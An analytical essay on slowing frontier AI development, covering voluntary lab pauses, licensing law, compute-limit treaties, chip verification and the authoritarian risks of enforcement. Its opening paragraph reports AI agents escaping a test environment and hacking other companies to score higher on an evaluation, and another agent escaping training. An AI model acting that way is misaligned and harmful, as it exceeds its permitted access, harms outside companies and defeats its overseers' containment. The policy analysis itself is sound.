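On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company also paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost".

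That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He expected labs to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI*, 2026).

A voluntary pause requires no power over anyone else, but it lasts only as long as the company is willing to fall behind its competitors. Outsiders also have trouble checking it. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact what METR published. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence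 could help other AI developers go faster.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access like that of its own risk staff. The evaluators would observe the company closely, but with its consent.

### One country's rules

A national law can bind every AI company in the country, including those that don't want to slow down. American rules so far mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on this law and similar ones in New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

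A law meant to slow AI would need more, such as a license for large training runs or Amodei's proposed power to block unsafe models, but the regulator would still be watching a few companies. *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a hostile commentary in From the New World on a 2023 proposal for frontier AI regulation, concedes that rules aimed at AI and hardware companies at least spare ordinary users. It still warns that regulators could take control of the companies and make them censor or attack individuals.

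The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes it reasonable to fear that a government could abuse the power to license AI training. The government blacklisted the company for refusing to drop its terms on mass surveillance. If that government had also issued training licenses, it could have threatened to stop the company from developing new models. A license law would therefore need to list the safety grounds for refusing a license and let companies appeal quickly to an independent court. Otherwise, it could contribute to elite capture even without surveillance of citizens.

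### Pacing among labs and governments

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*), but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Amodei signed the statement six months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable.

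In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on November 30 to pace development by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

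Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, labs could game it, and a limit would push them toward reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A lab could hold its raw model just within the limit and keep improving it in the later stage.

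An inspector could check a model's perplexity without surveilling the public, though they would need to run the raw model on text it had not seen before. This could expose company secrets, as the METR assessment shows, but not anybody's private messages. Hidden models are a harder problem because no test can measure them, so an agreement between rivals who expect each other to cheat also has to cover the chips.

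Governments have not gone that far. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. None of these measures limits training, so they need little enforcement and would do little to slow AI.

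Enemies have agreed to much more in arms control. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban their intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years stationed at a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors counted missiles and had no reason to watch citizens.

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after signing it. Biological laboratories are much easier to hide than missile factories, and many legitimate ones use the same equipment as a weapons program. Whether an AI agreement would be more like the missile treaty or the biological one depends largely on how much computing power dangerous AI requires.

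### A proposal for a worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has published a detailed plan for a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing models.

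They argue that anything narrower would gain little time. An American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A US-Chinese agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next closest country caught up. So a slowdown of a year or two might need only the consent of the US and China, while one lasting decades would need power over everyone.

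The coalition would mainly limit the number of operations in a training run. It would prohibit runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train R1. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would rule out new models trained at or near that scale.

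To enforce the limit, the coalition would find existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. It would track new chips from the few factories that can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do most of this checking.

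The 16-chip limit is much lower than the size of a frontier data center because smaller training runs can use sites that are easier to hide. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second in training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 10,000 chips about four months, and a site that size is hard to hide. But a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take 1,000 chips less than two weeks. Those chips would cost about $31 million and use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, so they could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Sixteen chips would need about two years for the same run. Training often requires a few large, visible sites, but this is less true at the level where this treaty would draw the line.

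The plan also restricts research on better AI methods, the part that comes closest to policing individuals. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. The coalition would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. If a country refused to cooperate, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the country's projects.

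Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse centralized AI infrastructure and the power to monitor training and track researchers. But they judge that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If superintelligence arrives soon, they expect a private company to build it with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give the world time to set up institutions to govern it.

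This comparison is weaker than it looks, because those few people could become dictators only if the superintelligence obeyed them. Scher and colleagues do not expect developers to solve alignment in time, and a loss of human control would not be authoritarian lock-in. They support the halt mainly to prevent extinction. The halt's effect on lock-in depends on how likely a small group is to control superintelligence, which they do not estimate.

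They propose to limit abuse through international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. As precedents, they cite the US government's inspections of nuclear facilities and its extensive surveillance, including of Americans. The surveillance example is not very reassuring. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Accountable government did correct this abuse, but it took more than a decade. The public learned how far the collection went from a leak in 2013, and Congress ended the program in 2015.

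A long halt also gives people many years to misuse the powers used to enforce it. In the waiting model, the risk of misuse adds to the yearly hazard. If enforcement raised the chance of lock-in by 0.2 percentage points a year, a 30-year halt would add about 6 percentage points of risk. The halt would reduce the total risk of lock-in only if it lowered the risk from AGI's eventual arrival by more than that.

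### Chips as a route to control

Critics of controls on computing power think the comparison with uranium is misleading. In quantity, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor enrichment plants without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose and are used for medical research, films, weather forecasts and much else. These critics argue that a system strict enough to stop the dangerous uses would also have to inspect everyone's legitimate ones, because no known method detects only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private.

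The critics add that whoever ran such a system would hold great power at a time when democracy is weakening in many countries. Leaders who wanted to stay in office could use the system to lock in their rule, which would itself be a catastrophe.

The privacy objection is strongest against rules about how people use AI, because an inspector can't judge whether a particular use is dangerous without knowing what the user is doing. To enforce a limit on training, an inspector only needs to know where the chips are and whether they are doing a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats these as two of the main things a treaty would have to verify, along with whether the results of model tests are genuine, and none of the three requires reading what people type into a chatbot.

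Researchers are also developing ways to verify facts about a computer without exposing what is on it. One is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area and issues a signed record of which program it ran. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true, such as that a run stayed under the limit, without revealing anything else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider confidential computing promising for treaties. In early 2025, zero-knowledge proofs still required enormous extra computation and did not keep a model's design secret.

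Better verification would not resolve the concern that controlling chips gives governments too much power. A government that decides who may have more than 16 chips could refuse them to a newspaper, a university or a rival's business without reading anyone's messages. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, so an authoritarian regime would share control over the world's most advanced computing from the start. The two countries could agree to use the council against everyone else, though neither could easily use it against the other.

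### Fear of catastrophe and the world state

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks that fear of existential risks will lead to tyranny. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that people's "default political solution" to these risks is "one-world governance", according to *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist, the deceiver in Christian prophecy, would take over the world by talking about "Armageddon nonstop" and telling people what they needed to regulate. In *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, d'Ancona quotes him calling a one-world totalitarian state "another type of a bad singularity".

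Thiel has developed the idea in an essay for the magazine *First Things*. Fortune (2026) describes the essay's Antichrist as a peace-obsessed leader who uses the language of safety and global coordination, and says this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel.

Thiel shares Caplan's concern about world government, but he also predicts how one would come about. The nuclear age is evidence against his prediction. Fear of nuclear war was intense and well founded, but the American proposal of 1946 for international control failed and no world government followed. Instead, countries agreed to a patchwork of treaties and inspectors with limited powers, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Thiel's claim is more plausible if he means only that frightened people accept more surveillance, as Americans did after 2001.

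Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explores how much surveillance the world might need to protect itself from dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people in every million might want to use it, and the threat of punishment would not stop all of them.

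Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, the world will at some point almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilization. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

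To show what complete prevention might take, Nick Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would take less than 1 percent of its economic output. In his example of a nuclear bomb that is easy to make, he thinks that after the loss of a few cities the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

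Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and does not recommend the Panopticon. He warns that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that a harmful ideology could end political progress if it captured a world government. He later told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

His categories also help show what kind of control AI would require. He lists AI among the technologies that might reward states for striking first. Surveillance of citizens would do little about that danger, and he thinks such surveillance might even make conflict between states worse. The remedy would be a way to make governments keep their agreements with each other. Watching individuals would be necessary only if they or small groups could build or run a catastrophic AI system by themselves.

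### Why later controls would be more intrusive

That condition may be approaching. The computation needed to match a given model falls about threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in just over four years, and the 16 unmonitored chips that now need two years for a prohibited run could train an equally capable model in about a week. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

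If training methods kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually be able to train dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone could monitor all those computers, and they think it would be morally wrong to try. They therefore want to restrict research now to avoid having to watch everyone later. The problem is more pressing if Kaplan is right that better methods have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, because an agreement that counts only chips would weaken every year.

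Existing models create a similar problem. Scher and colleagues warn that if somebody trains a model that is dangerous to use, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would be more invasive than controlling training alone. Controlling the use of open-weight models could require monitoring private computers. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier.

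An early, limited agreement would therefore need less surveillance than a late one, provided it also slowed the spread of better methods. But governments would gain new powers before they knew whether the danger was real, and such powers are hard to take back. Waiting would avoid granting them unnecessarily, but it would postpone the decision until after a disaster, when Bostrom expects public support for extreme measures to be greatest.
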